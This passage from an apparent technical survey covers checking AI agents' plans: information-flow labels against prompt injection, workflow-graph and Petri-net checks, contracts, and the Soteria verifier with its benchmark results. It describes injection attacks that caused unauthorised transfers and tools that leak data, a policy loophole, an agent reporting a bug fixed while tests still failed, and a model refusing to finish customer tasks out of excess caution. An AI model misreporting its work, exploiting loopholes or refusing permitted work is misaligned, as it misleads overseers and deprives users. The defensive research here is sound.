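where S_out(r) and T_out(r) are the two parts of out(r). In other words, nothing may enter the store that is more secret or less trusted than the reading tool's label admits. SPA takes the deployer's settings on trust, so a mistake here would go unnoticed.

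Others have built checks for this. Denning and Denning required the linker to confirm, before a program ran, that each outside file's actual label matched the one declared in the program. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar condition in *ROPE* for records that an agent can both update and read. A value may enter a field only if the platform generated it or it passed a rule at least as strict as every rule governing later uses of the field. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores a label with each file and applies it when a later command reads the file. This is safer than a fixed baseline but coarse, because each file has only one label, so a single untrusted line affects the whole file. SPA also restores the original labels of results it saves between requests, but not those of data stored inside tools.

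A single tool call can also hide a whole data flow. *APPA* (2026) describes a tool that reads internal data and sends it outside in the same operation. A label check before the call passes because the data hasn't been read yet. SPA would have the same weakness if a deployer installed such a tool and allowed it to take public inputs. The tool's output would be labeled confidential, but the data would already have been sent outside.

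### What the check cost on AgentDojo

In their AgentDojo runs, Girrens and Wang used GPT-5.4-nano as both the planner and the quarantined model. The attacker knew which tools the malicious goal required and in what order.

| Measure | Flow check off | Flow check on |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without attacks | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Utility under attack | 54.7% | 29.5% |
| Attack success | 0.4% | 0.0% |
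| Runs that reached execution | about 81% | about 37% |
| Runs stopped by the flow check | none | about 53% |

All four successful attacks were on the same banking task. Injected text passed through the quarantined model into tools that should have had trusted inputs, causing three unauthorised transfers and a password change. Variant (e) has the same weakness. The flow check blocked all four attacks.

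The flow check should matter most against planted false values, which AgentDojo hardly tests. On that benchmark, the check stops four attacks in 949 and lowers utility by 24 points, which looks like too small a benefit for the lost utility.

The loss was 35 percentage points in the travel suite, 28.6 in Slack, 25 in office and 6.25 in banking. The banking figure probably understates the loss, because five of the 16 banking tasks count as completed even if the agent does nothing, so rejecting those plans doesn't lower the score.

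Girrens and Wang also split each task into two to five requests, to test whether saved results could carry an attack from one request to a later one. The flow check reduced utility from 62.5% to 35.3%, and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. The two attacks that AgentDojo still counted as successful occurred in runs whose plans the checker had rejected, so they look like scoring errors. But few of the attacks targeted saved results, so this is weak evidence about delayed attacks. Another mode hid the real tools' descriptions from the planner. It completed only 14.1% of the original tasks even without the flow check, mostly because the system could not match the tools the planner had made up to real ones.

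### Policy or language?

The policy and its labels caused the 24-point drop, since the language and the model were the same in both conditions. CaMeL and TypeGuard use languages that can express far more than SPA's, but their completion rates fell by similar amounts. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking suite with GPT-5.2, and it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. They also cite results for TypeGuard, whose plans are Haskell programs. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

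Much of this is due to the tasks. Ma and colleagues classified the 57 tasks in the banking, Slack and travel suites. In 26, the user names the action but the agent has to read some value from elsewhere, and in six more, outside content determines the action. If the policy treats that content as untrusted and the action requires trusted inputs, the checker has to reject the plan, whatever language it is written in.

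How much SPA's language reduces task completion is much less clear, because the failures with the flow check off have mixed causes, and Girrens and Wang did not run GPT-5.4-nano as an ordinary agent that chooses one call at a time. If that agent had completed 55% of the tasks, the language and planning ahead would together reduce completion by almost nothing. If it had completed 85%, they would reduce it by more than the policy does, and separating the effect of the language from that of planning ahead would require a further experiment.

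The results on the split tasks are slight evidence that long plans are a problem. Counting each task equally, utility without the flow check rose from 52.6% to 60.8% when the agent could make a new plan for each request. But splitting the tasks also changed their wording and kept the conversation between requests, so the improvement could have had another cause.

### Recovering some of the lost tasks

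Girrens and Wang propose three remedies that SPA does not implement: labels for individual fields, separate requirements for each argument, and *endorsement*, a step that raises a value's trust level after an explicit check.

A separate label for each field would help if the register also contained a description written by the supplier. With one label for the whole record, that description would make the user's own figures untrusted too, while separate labels would keep them usable. A separate requirement for each argument would let the payment tool take its reference line from the invoice and still require a trusted account number. Neither remedy would allow (e), where the account number itself is untrusted.

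Ma and colleagues' system, ROPE, gives some evidence about how well requirements on individual arguments work. A model reads the user's request and decides where each sensitive argument may come from, such as the request itself, a named sender or the user's own records. Ordinary code then checks each value when the agent makes the call. On AgentDyn, with the old GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3% and task completion from 46.7% to 36.7%. ROPE is flexible partly because it ignores implicit flows, so an injection can still influence which permitted value the agent chooses, or prompt an unwanted payment to a genuine payee. Because the checks happen at runtime, ROPE may also stop a task halfway.

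Endorsement could allow (e). Garby and colleagues tested a version in which the agent writes endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so these differences could be partly chance. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were on a task that told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. An endorsement that lets the agent pay a genuine bill from a file will also let it pay a forged one, unless there is a further test. For (e), the payee list could provide that test, but it would also block payments to new suppliers.

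Some of the rejections may be avoidable without loosening the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that planners in existing systems of this kind aren't given the rules their plans must satisfy. It proposes giving the planner each tool's policy and letting it ask the user to endorse particular data. A planner told that supplier documents were untrusted could write (b) with the total from the register, and the checker would accept it under the same rules.

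## Workflow and dataflow graphs: checking the shape of a plan

A list of steps imposes an order even on steps that don't need one. If a plan reads three invoices and compares their totals, an executor could read all three at once. A *dataflow graph* records only the dependencies. Its nodes are operations, and each edge carries a value from the operation that produces it to one that uses it. A *control-flow graph* looks similar, but its edges show the order in which operations can run. An edge from "approve" to "pay" means that payment may come next after approval, whether or not any value passes between them.

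LLMCompiler, a system from late 2023, is an early example of a model writing a dataflow graph. A planner model turned the user's request into an acyclic graph of tool calls, a second component released each call once its inputs were ready, and an executor ran the released calls in parallel. Its developers reported that it ran up to 3.7 times faster than a ReAct agent and cost up to 6.7 times less. The models of that time are obsolete, but making independent calls one after another wastes time with any model.

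This form makes several checks simple. A required input is missing if it has no incoming edge and no fixed value. An edge has a type error if the tools' schemas give different types for its two ends. To find a cycle, a checker repeatedly deletes nodes that have no incoming edges. If some nodes can't be deleted, the graph has a cycle, and the calls in that cycle would wait for each other forever.

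Two calls can run in parallel if no path connects them and their tools don't affect each other in some other way. For example, a graph may have no edge between "pay the invoice" and "read the account balance", yet the balance depends on which happens first. The graph doesn't show state that tools keep, so someone has to declare such conflicts or add an edge.

### Turning a rule into a search

A graph with only data dependencies has no branches or loops, so most workflow languages add control-flow edges. Developers often build agents in frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, where a graph determines which step may follow which. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a checker for these graphs. The graphs in their study come from developers, but the same check would work on a graph written by a model. It has four stages:

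1. An extractor reads the framework's own objects and produces a common graph. It marks each node as a tool, a model call, a router, a human step and so on, and lists the tools that each tool node uses.
2. Structural checks look for faults in the graph itself, such as an exit that no path reaches, a step with no successor, or a cycle with no way out.
3. A compiler turns each rule about the order of events into a *finite automaton*, a small machine that changes state as events occur and has a special state for violations.
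4. A search explores the graph and the automaton together. If it reaches the violation state, it reports the path that led there.

Take variant (c), paying every unpaid invoice, with one approval step added:

```
start -> list -> approve -> pay -> more?
more? -- yes --> pay
more? -- no ---> end
```

The rule "approval before payment" needs an automaton with three states:

| State | After "approve" | After "pay" |
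|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The search works on pairs of the node about to run and the automaton's current state. It starts at (start, waiting), then visits (list, waiting), (approve, waiting), (pay, approved) and (more?, approved). From there, one edge leads to (end, approved) and the other back to (pay, approved), which the search has already visited. The search has covered every route without finding a violation, so the plan passes.

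Under this rule, a single approval covers every payment. A stricter rule could require a new approval for each payment. The only change to the automaton is that paying in the "approved" state now leads back to "waiting". The search then goes from (pay, approved) to (more?, waiting) and (pay, waiting), and the second payment violates the rule. Sending the "yes" edge back to "approve" instead of "pay" fixes the plan.

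This is also why a checker can handle cycles when it ignores data. The loop allows infinitely many routes, but with six nodes and three states there are at most 18 pairs. Two routes that reach the same pair can go on to satisfy or break the rule in the same ways, so the checker needs to follow only one of them, however many invoices there are. But for variant (d), this search can't establish that the plan stays within the $2,000 budget, because the graph contains no amounts.

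Agentproof's rule language can't directly express "approval before payment", because its rules only constrain what happens after a step. For example, a rule can require that B follows A before A happens again. A separate check for approvals deletes all the human steps from the graph, and the plan fails if a route to the payment remains. This check can't require a new approval for each payment. It also ignores the human's answer, so a plan would pass even if the "refuse" edge also led to "pay".

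Xavier and colleagues include a sample rule on approval for software deployments, but it requires approval *after* the deployment. Their automaton reaches the violation state only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a plan that deploys once and never seeks approval would pass.

### Paths that no run can take

Ignoring data also causes false rejections. Suppose a rule forbids bank transfers without approval. A plan asks for approval if an invoice is $500 or more, records the invoice, and then tests the amount again. It pays by bank transfer if the amount is $500 or more and by card otherwise.

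One route through the graph takes the "no" branch at the first test and the "yes" branch at the second, which leads to an unapproved transfer. No run can take this route, because the amount doesn't change between the tests, but the search follows both branches at each test and so rejects the plan. The proposer can avoid the problem by testing the amount once and putting the approval and the transfer on the same branch. Alternatively, a checker could analyze the conditions themselves, as systems that verify guards with a theorem prover do.

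Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen in practice. They tested Agentproof on 18 small workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate defects. The structural checks found all of the planted defects, which affected five workflows. Ten workflows had no human step, though some of these arguably didn't need one. Because the defects were planted, the results don't show how common such defects are.

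Xavier and colleagues also wrote 15 rules and compared the search with 180 random simulated runs. The search found the violations that the runs had found. It also found that one workflow had a path with a missing review step, which the random runs had not detected because they never took that path. The structural checks were fast, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

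The extractor seems more worrying than the search. In LangGraph, it recognises human steps by looking for words such as "human" in their names. If a developer calls the step "manager_signoff", the extractor treats it as a model call, and the checker may reject a good plan. The extractor could also make the worse error of counting a model step called "humanize_text" as an approval.

### Parallel branches and deadlock

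Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds no violation, no run breaks the rule. But they define a run as a single path through the graph, and some of their graphs have parallel branches. Suppose a plan starts two deployments at once and each branch then asks for approval. Each path contains one deployment followed by one approval, so the search finds no violation of their deployment rule. In a real run, both deployments could happen before either approval, which breaks the rule.

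*Petri nets*, a much older notation, can represent this. A Petri net has *places* that hold tokens and *transitions* that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. Several tokens can be in the net at once, so it can represent several activities under way at the same time. A *workflow net* is a Petri net with one starting place and one final place. According to van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, such a net is *sound* if it meets three conditions:

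- From any situation that can arise, it is still possible to finish.
- When a token reaches the final place, no other tokens remain.
- Every transition can occur in at least one run.

Here "sound" describes the plan, whereas a sound check is one that never accepts a violation.

A typical failure is a *deadlock*, in which activities wait for something that can never happen. Suppose a router sends an invoice to either "small" or "large" handling, and the two branches meet at a step that waits for both. Only one branch runs, so the plan stops at that step. Agentproof's graph doesn't record whether a step waits for one incoming branch or all, so its structural checks would pass this plan.

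People often make this kind of mistake. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 business process models, at least 10% of which contained errors. In a widely used set of 604 models from the software company SAP, 20.9% had errors, many of them from joining branches in a way that didn't match how they had split. These figures are better evidence than Agentproof's that such checks are worthwhile, although they concern processes designed by people rather than plans written by models.

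Checking gets harder as the notation becomes more expressive. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, proved that checking soundness is EXPSPACE-complete for workflow nets in general, so the memory needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the net. For *free-choice* nets, which restrict how choices and waiting can interact, a checker needs only polynomial time. Many simple workflow notations fall within this class.

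Adding cancellation makes soundness undecidable. An agent that searches three sources at once might cancel the other two searches when one succeeds. In a Petri net, this takes a transition that removes every token from part of the net, however many there are. Van der Aalst and colleagues showed that no program can decide soundness for all nets with such transitions. They left open one variant of soundness, which requires a net to finish properly however many cases start together. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) proved that this variant is undecidable too.

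Blondin and colleagues also found a partial workaround. Their procedure always stops and correctly reports either that the net is sound for a single case or that it is unsound for some number of cases. If both are true, it reports one of them. The procedure can take astronomically long to run, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

The undecidability results are probably less of an obstacle for agent plans than they look, because they depend on nets in which tokens can pile up without limit. A plan with a fixed maximum number of activities under way at once has finitely many states, so a program can in principle examine them all. Regis, Villar and Ricci did so in *Fluent Logic Workflow Analyser* (2014) for an order-fulfilment process with 58 tasks and two cancellation regions. The process had 13,164 states, and each property took at most a second to check.

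### Plumbing: typed channels between agents

In some workflows, several agents exchange messages continuously. *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) describes plumbing, a language for connecting such agents. Each connection is a stream of messages with a declared type. Besides agents and ordinary programs, a graph can contain operations that copy a stream, discard it, merge two streams, transform messages, or filter them by a condition. A *barrier* waits for one message from each of two streams and passes them on as a pair.

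In one of Waites's examples, a composer drafts a job application letter, a checker compares it with the applicant's documents, and a critic scores how compelling it is. If the checker rejects the draft or the critic scores it below 85, the comments go back to the composer. Before anything runs, the compiler checks that each output has the type required by the input it connects to, including in the feedback loops.

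The critic should judge the letter without seeing the applicant's documents, and Waites attributes this separation to the types. The wiring prevents the documents from going directly to the critic, but the critic's input includes a text field for the checker's comments. The type allows any text in that field, including a passage copied from the documents. The secrecy labels described in the previous section would stay attached to the copied passage, whereas these types only describe its format.

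Waites writes that the compiler can check for deadlocks "within limits". Some deadlocks come from the wiring alone. If a barrier needs a message from a feedback loop that produces messages only after the barrier has released one, neither can start. Waites later added an operation that emits a single message, partly to start such loops. Other deadlocks depend on values. If one input to a barrier passes through a filter, the barrier may wait forever for a message that the filter has removed, and the types don't show whether this will happen.

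Feedback loops can also run forever without getting stuck. In the letter example, the critic might never give a score of 85. The project's documentation, quantumsoftwarelab's *Plumbing*, states that the language does not prove that every pipeline terminates. A limit on rounds or spending would have to stop the loop at runtime.

Plumbing can also enforce the order of a conversation through *session types*, which declare who sends what and when. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) uses one to shorten an agent's memory. A supervising process tells the agent to pause, requests its memory, sends back a summary, and tells it to resume. The compiler turns this declaration into a chain of barriers that hold each command until the reply to the previous one arrives. If a reply never arrives, the chain keeps waiting and the agent stays paused.

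A language can give a stronger guarantee if it restricts what programs can do. *Categorical Message Passing Language (CaMPL) for programmers* (Hashimoto, Berg and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a general language for communicating processes whose type system rules out both deadlock and *livelock*, in which processes stay active without making progress. The guarantee covers only programs without general recursion, the unrestricted form of repetition.

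### Contracts for model steps

A graph can be well connected and still require a step to use information it doesn't have. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) addresses this by giving each model step a *contract*, which consists of a *precondition* that must be true before the step and a *postcondition* that the step should make true. In the invoice task, the postcondition of the step that extracts the total might be that a field called "total" contains a number, and the step that compares the total with $500 would have this as its precondition.

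Their checker uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. It first checks the graph's structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that nothing before it could have written. It then tries to prove that each step's precondition follows from the inputs and the postconditions of earlier steps.

Some of the conditions concern what a step can read. In one programming workflow, each step started without the earlier conversation, although its instructions referred to earlier findings. The checker reported that the step meant to verify a bug fix had no access to the evidence it needed. In a workflow for multiple-choice questions, the model assessed the answers in turn within one conversation, so its assessment of one answer could influence the next. The checker rejected this because the contract required independent assessments.

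The proofs rest on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec: if a step's precondition holds, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postcondition, though it won't necessarily do so. In one run, GPT-5.2 followed a workflow that had passed the check but, at the verification step, treated a bug as fixed while tests were still failing. Wang and colleagues therefore check the postconditions again on the record of the run. They use Lean or ordinary code where possible, and a model as judge for conditions stated only in words.

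A model also writes the contracts from the English instructions for each step. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 conditions by hand, they found 36 errors, and correcting them changed no verdicts. Most of the errors made a condition too permissive, which could let a faulty plan pass. The review covered only 12 workflows, too few to give a good estimate of how often that would happen.

To test whether the verdicts are useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, then had five other models carry them out.

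| Tasks | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

All five models did better with the passing workflows on both benchmarks. But each benchmark had only six workflows, and the passing ones for software also tended to have more precise variable specifications and better retry loops, so the check may partly be selecting workflows that are better written in general. The workflows that failed the check still solved over 40% of the software problems.

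### What a fixed graph leaves out

Designers of business workflows long ago faced the problem that the number of steps can depend on earlier results. In *YAWL*, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede compared 15 workflow products on 20 common patterns and found that most of the products directly supported fewer than half of the patterns. Several patterns involve repeating a task and differ in when the number of repetitions becomes known.

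If the agent has to pay three named invoices, the planner can draw three payment nodes. If it has to pay every invoice on a list, the number of invoices becomes known during the run but before the first payment, so a "for each" step is enough. The hardest case is when new items appear while the agent is working on the others. Van der Aalst and ter Hofstede give the example of an insurance claim in which one witness names another. A loop can handle the witnesses one at a time, but processing them in parallel and continuing only when all are finished requires a count of the active copies of the step. The designer of an ordinary Petri net has to model that count, while their language, YAWL, has it built in.

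Steps whose *kind* depends on results are more difficult. An agent that investigates a failed payment might need to search the mailbox, call the bank or read a contract, depending on what it finds. The planner can add a branch for each possibility it foresees. For the rest, it can add a single node in which a model investigates and chooses its own tool calls. This restores flexibility, but the order of calls inside the node is no longer part of the graph, so the search can't check it. If the model has access to the payment tool inside the node, the checker has to assume that the model might use it at any point there.

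Some frameworks instead allow the graph to change during the run. Xavier and colleagues point out that the original guarantee may then no longer hold, and that the checker has to examine the new graph. The check is fast enough to repeat after every change, but it should start from the agent's current position and the automaton's current state, because an approval may already have been given or used. If the checker rejects the new graph, the agent is left partway through the task, as it is when a runtime check blocks a call.

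## Guarded state plans: checking conditions and required steps

A search over a workflow graph treats every branch as possible, so it rejected the invoice plan that tested the same $500 limit twice. Soteria, the planning system of He and colleagues, takes the conditions into account. The proposer writes each condition as a formula, and a theorem prover works out what must be true whenever the agent reaches a given step. The checker can then rule out impossible routes and prove facts about amounts and reservation numbers that are not yet known.

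### States, guards and calls

A Soteria plan consists of named states joined by transitions. A transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call. It may also update variables, and then it moves to another state. When a state has several transitions, each has a *guard*, a condition on the plan's variables that must be true for the transition to run. A plan ends in an *accepting* state if the work is done, or in a *halting* state if the agent cannot safely continue. Conditions are Python-style expressions, so Soteria's plans can do arithmetic and combine tests with "and" and "or", which SPA's plans cannot.

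He and colleagues illustrate the language with an airline customer who wants to cancel a reservation. The agent must first confirm that no flight on the reservation has already flown. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the customer must also have booked within the last 24 hours. A model might write this plan:

```
lookup:       resv = get_reservation(rid)            -> check_age
check_age:    hrs = hours_between(resv.created, now) -> check_rules
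check_rules:  if hrs <= 24                           -> do_cancel
              else                                   -> not_permitted
do_cancel:    cancel_reservation(rid, reason)        -> done

accepting: done        halting: not_permitted
```

The plan checks the age of the booking but not whether a flight has already been flown. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy, so it would carry out the call even if one had been.

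### What the checker knows at each state

Every tool has a contract, as the model steps in Lean4Agent do. From these contracts, the checker builds a formula Σ(s) for each state s, covering every combination of values that the variables could have there. It starts from the plan's own precondition, here that the reservation number is valid. A transition from s to s′ with guard g then contributes

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ effect

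to Σ(s′), where *effect* is the tool's postcondition or, for an assignment, the variable's new value. If several transitions lead to s′, the checker joins their contributions with "or".

The checker can establish what holds at each of these steps without an actual reservation. At *check_rules*, *resv* is something the lookup tool can return for this reservation, and *hrs* is the time since the booking. The guard on the transition to *do_cancel* adds the condition that *hrs* is at most 24.

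The invoice plan with two tests now passes. The agent reaches the second test with an approval if the invoice is $500 or more, and without one if it is smaller. The guard on the bank transfer excludes the smaller invoices, so every transfer follows an approval.

### What the prover has to show

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and adds claims that the verifier must prove. The claims cover tool contracts, policy, and progress, which has two parts. Dantas and colleagues describe other projects in which a model writes the Dafny code and its annotations. Soteria's proposer writes only the plan, so it can't weaken a claim to make the proof succeed.

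| Condition | What Dafny must prove | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tool contracts | Σ(s) ∧ g implies the tool's precondition, for every call | It pays an amount that could be zero, and the tool requires a positive one |
| Progress: no dead branches | Some combination of values satisfies Σ(s), for every non-terminal state | It has a state for bookings both under 24 and over 48 hours old |
| Progress: no dead ends | Σ(s) implies that at least one guard is true | It handles bookings under 24 and over 24 hours old, but not exactly 24 |
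| Policy | Every rule is true at every terminal state | It cancels without the flown check |

The cancellation plan passes both progress tests, since "at most 24" and "else" cover every case. A dead branch is harmless, but rejecting it catches a likely mistake. A plan that halted immediately would satisfy all the airline rules, because none of them requires the agent to do anything for the customer.

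### The call log

Σ(s) describes the current values of variables, while a rule such as "check before cancelling" is about the past. The checker therefore keeps some extra records that exist only in the proof. A counter numbers the steps, and each tool that a rule mentions has a log of its calls, with the step number, arguments and result of each. The rule about flown flights then becomes

∀ c ∈ cancellations, ∃ d ∈ flown checks: d.step < c.step ∧ d.rid = c.rid ∧ d.result = true

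In words, a flown check must have found no flown flights on a reservation before the plan cancels it. When the faulty plan reaches *done*, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown checks is empty. Dafny can't prove the claim, and Soteria sends the proposer a diagnosis identifying the broken rule.

To pass, the plan needs both the missing call and a guard that allows the cancellation only when the answer is "true". Without the guard, the cancellation can still follow a "false" answer, and the proof fails. Agentproof's approval check, by contrast, did not depend on what the human decided. Comparing reservation numbers also goes beyond the graph search, which used only event names.

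Because Dafny checks the rules at the end of every path, the rules can also require later steps. One of He and colleagues' rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A plan that omits the read fails the check before anything runs. A monitor that checks one call at a time would have no call to block, because the write is permitted and the violation is a missing read.

A system can also enforce such duties without a written plan. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a procedure manual into temporal logic and works out in advance which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would help fulfil an outstanding duty. During the run, it blocks the harmful calls, suggests a helpful one, and doesn't let the agent finish while a duty is outstanding. An agent that must book a trip therefore can't stop after checking the distance. But nobody can inspect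 the agent's course of action beforehand, and the agent may make any number of permitted calls that don't advance the task.

Only two of the 98 rules in Soteria's evaluation require a later step, so its results say little about this advantage of planning ahead.

### Where a value came from

The checker also records which tools' results went into each variable. If *resv* comes from the reservation lookup, it gets that tool's tag. An amount computed from *resv* inherits the tag, and assigning a constant to a variable clears its tags. A rule can then require that a refund amount derive from a lookup of the same reservation, whereas SPA's labels forbid data from reaching certain tools. In the invoice task, a tag rule could require every account number to come from the payee list. Variant (e) would fail this rule because it uses the number printed on the invoice.

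The tags are fairly coarse. They identify the tool but not the individual call, so a plan could look up two reservations and refund the first using the price of the second. A refund of ten times the price would also pass, because it still derives from the lookup. The tags follow only the variables in an assigned expression, so they miss the implicit flows that SPA tracks through conditions. None of the 98 rules uses this feature, so the evaluation doesn't test it.

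### Sub-plans with contracts

A customer may want to cancel a reservation and get a refund, and each procedure has its own rules. Soteria keeps a library of verified *sub-plans* for standard procedures. A larger plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool and states what to do if it succeeds or halts. When checking the larger plan, Dafny uses only the sub-plan's contract. This keeps the proofs small, but Dafny can prove a rule that relates a call in one sub-plan to a call in another only if their contracts include the necessary facts.

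He and colleagues tested the library on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing eight retries. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning turns ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%, and the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The conversations differed between the two conditions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

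The library also changed how plans failed. Without it, plans kept breaking the same rules across attempts, because fixing the violations meant redesigning the plan. With the library, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which a retry can easily fix. Much of the difficult work now goes into writing the library, which a model helps to do once for each domain, so requests that don't match a standard procedure should benefit less.

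### Guided and strict execution

In Soteria's default guided mode, the executor is a model, and its flowchart of the plan shrinks as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that cancels it disappears. The monitor adds each proposed call to the record of actual calls and evaluates the rules on real values, so it doesn't need the theorem prover. If a result violates the tool's postcondition, the run stops, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

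Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the model can make only the calls that the plan allows at its current state.

| | Guided mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plans it runs | Verified or partly verified | Fully verified only |
| Permitted calls | Any call that breaks no rule or contract | Only those the plan allows next |
| What enforces the rules | The monitor | The proof made before execution |
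| An extra, harmless lookup | Allowed | Blocked |

If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, guided mode still allows the lookup while strict mode blocks it. He et al. report no separate results for strict mode, so it is unknown how many tasks would fail because of this restriction.

In guided mode, the plan is only advice, and programming agents often depart from such plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) found that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, but that reminding agents of the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. The benefit of reminders suggests that Soteria's constantly updated flowchart is sensible.

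### Results on three benchmarks

He and colleagues ran Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, databases and other software. They compared it with an agent without guardrails and with three runtime systems. NeMo Guardrails has a model judge each call, AgentSpec applies formal rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions on the agent's behaviour. A run counts as a *success* only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule.

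This stricter measure makes sense. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 received full marks but a model judge had flagged a violation, and confirmed the violation in 30.

| Model | Airline: best baseline / Soteria | Retail: best baseline / Soteria | Toolathlon: best baseline / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
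| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Soteria's conformance was 100% with every model on every benchmark, and no baseline exceeded 93%. This is largely by design, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules the scorer uses. He et al. also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules were not fixed in advance.

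The rules are also looser than the airline's policy in places. The policy lets insured customers cancel only if the insurance covers their reason, but the formal rule accepts any insured reservation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) audits the same policy clause by clause and classifies this requirement as depending on the conversation as well as on tool calls. He and colleagues formalised only what can be checked from the tool calls.

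On Toolathlon, Soteria made Opus complete fewer tasks. Without guardrails, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%), but only five without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed eight (18.6%), all without breaking a rule. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rules. Some forbid serious damage, such as deleting resources from a live system, while others require good housekeeping, such as listing a folder before writing to it. A user who only wanted a correct file would have been better off without Soteria.

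### How much of the gain comes from planning?

The baseline is surprisingly low for the Opus retail result, which looks like the strongest evidence for Soteria. In He and colleagues' tests, Opus without guardrails completed 53.5% of the retail tasks, including those completed with violations. Anthropic measured 91.9% for the same model, also without guardrails. He and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort, while Anthropic used the maximum.

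At low effort, Opus often failed by being too cautious. It made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and handed 23 tasks to a human. In one case it identified the customer, found the order and looked up the products, but stopped without making the exchange. It completed the same exchange when given a plan that named the final step. So a large part of Soteria's gain may come from making a model think ahead when its settings discourage it. A comparison at equal cost would help settle this, but He and colleagues did not run one.

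The airline results have a different problem. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the later τ³-Bench changed 29 of the 50 tasks, and that two of the changed tasks interpret the same ambiguous clause differently, so a workaround is allowed in one and refused in the other. Anthropic left out its airline results because of such loopholes.

Soteria's rules have a similar gap. He et al. count it as a violation when an agent upgrades a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. But their rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class. A plan that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it would satisfy the rule.

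### What static verification achieved alone

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time, on the airline tasks with two models.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance / success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance / success |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% / 44% | 54% / 32% |
| With static verification | 80% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% / 50% | 58% / 38% |
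| With the monitor as well | 100% / 60% | 100% / 62% |

Static verification raised conformance by three tasks out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini and by one with Gemini, which could easily be chance. It is more likely that the gains were small because the executor departed from correct plans than because many plans never passed the check. Sub-plans largely solved the second problem for GPT-5.4-mini, but its conformance stayed at 80%.

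The monitor made a much larger difference, improving success as well as conformance. Success rose by 10 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 24 with Gemini, since an agent that learns why a call was wrong can often make the missing check and continue. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor without a plan also improved task completion. Averaged over three stronger models, completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks where the monitor blocked an action, completion rose by 31 points. This monitor can also use the reason a customer gives for cancelling, which Soteria's rules ignore.

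He and colleagues did not test their own monitor without a plan. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, for which they translated the same rules. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be chance. AgentSpec broke rules in about 9% of tasks and Soteria in none. With this model, a verified plan may add little to what a good monitor achieves. Soteria's advantage was much larger with the other three models, but those comparisons come from single runs.

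### The cost of planning

Planning made the customer-service tasks more expensive because the proposer writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Opus, the average cost rose from $0.32 without guardrails to $0.80 for an airline task, and from $0.37 to $0.64 for a retail task. With Gemini, the airline tasks cost almost seven times as much. The median planning time was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and the slowest 1% of turns took at least about 5 to 8 seconds.

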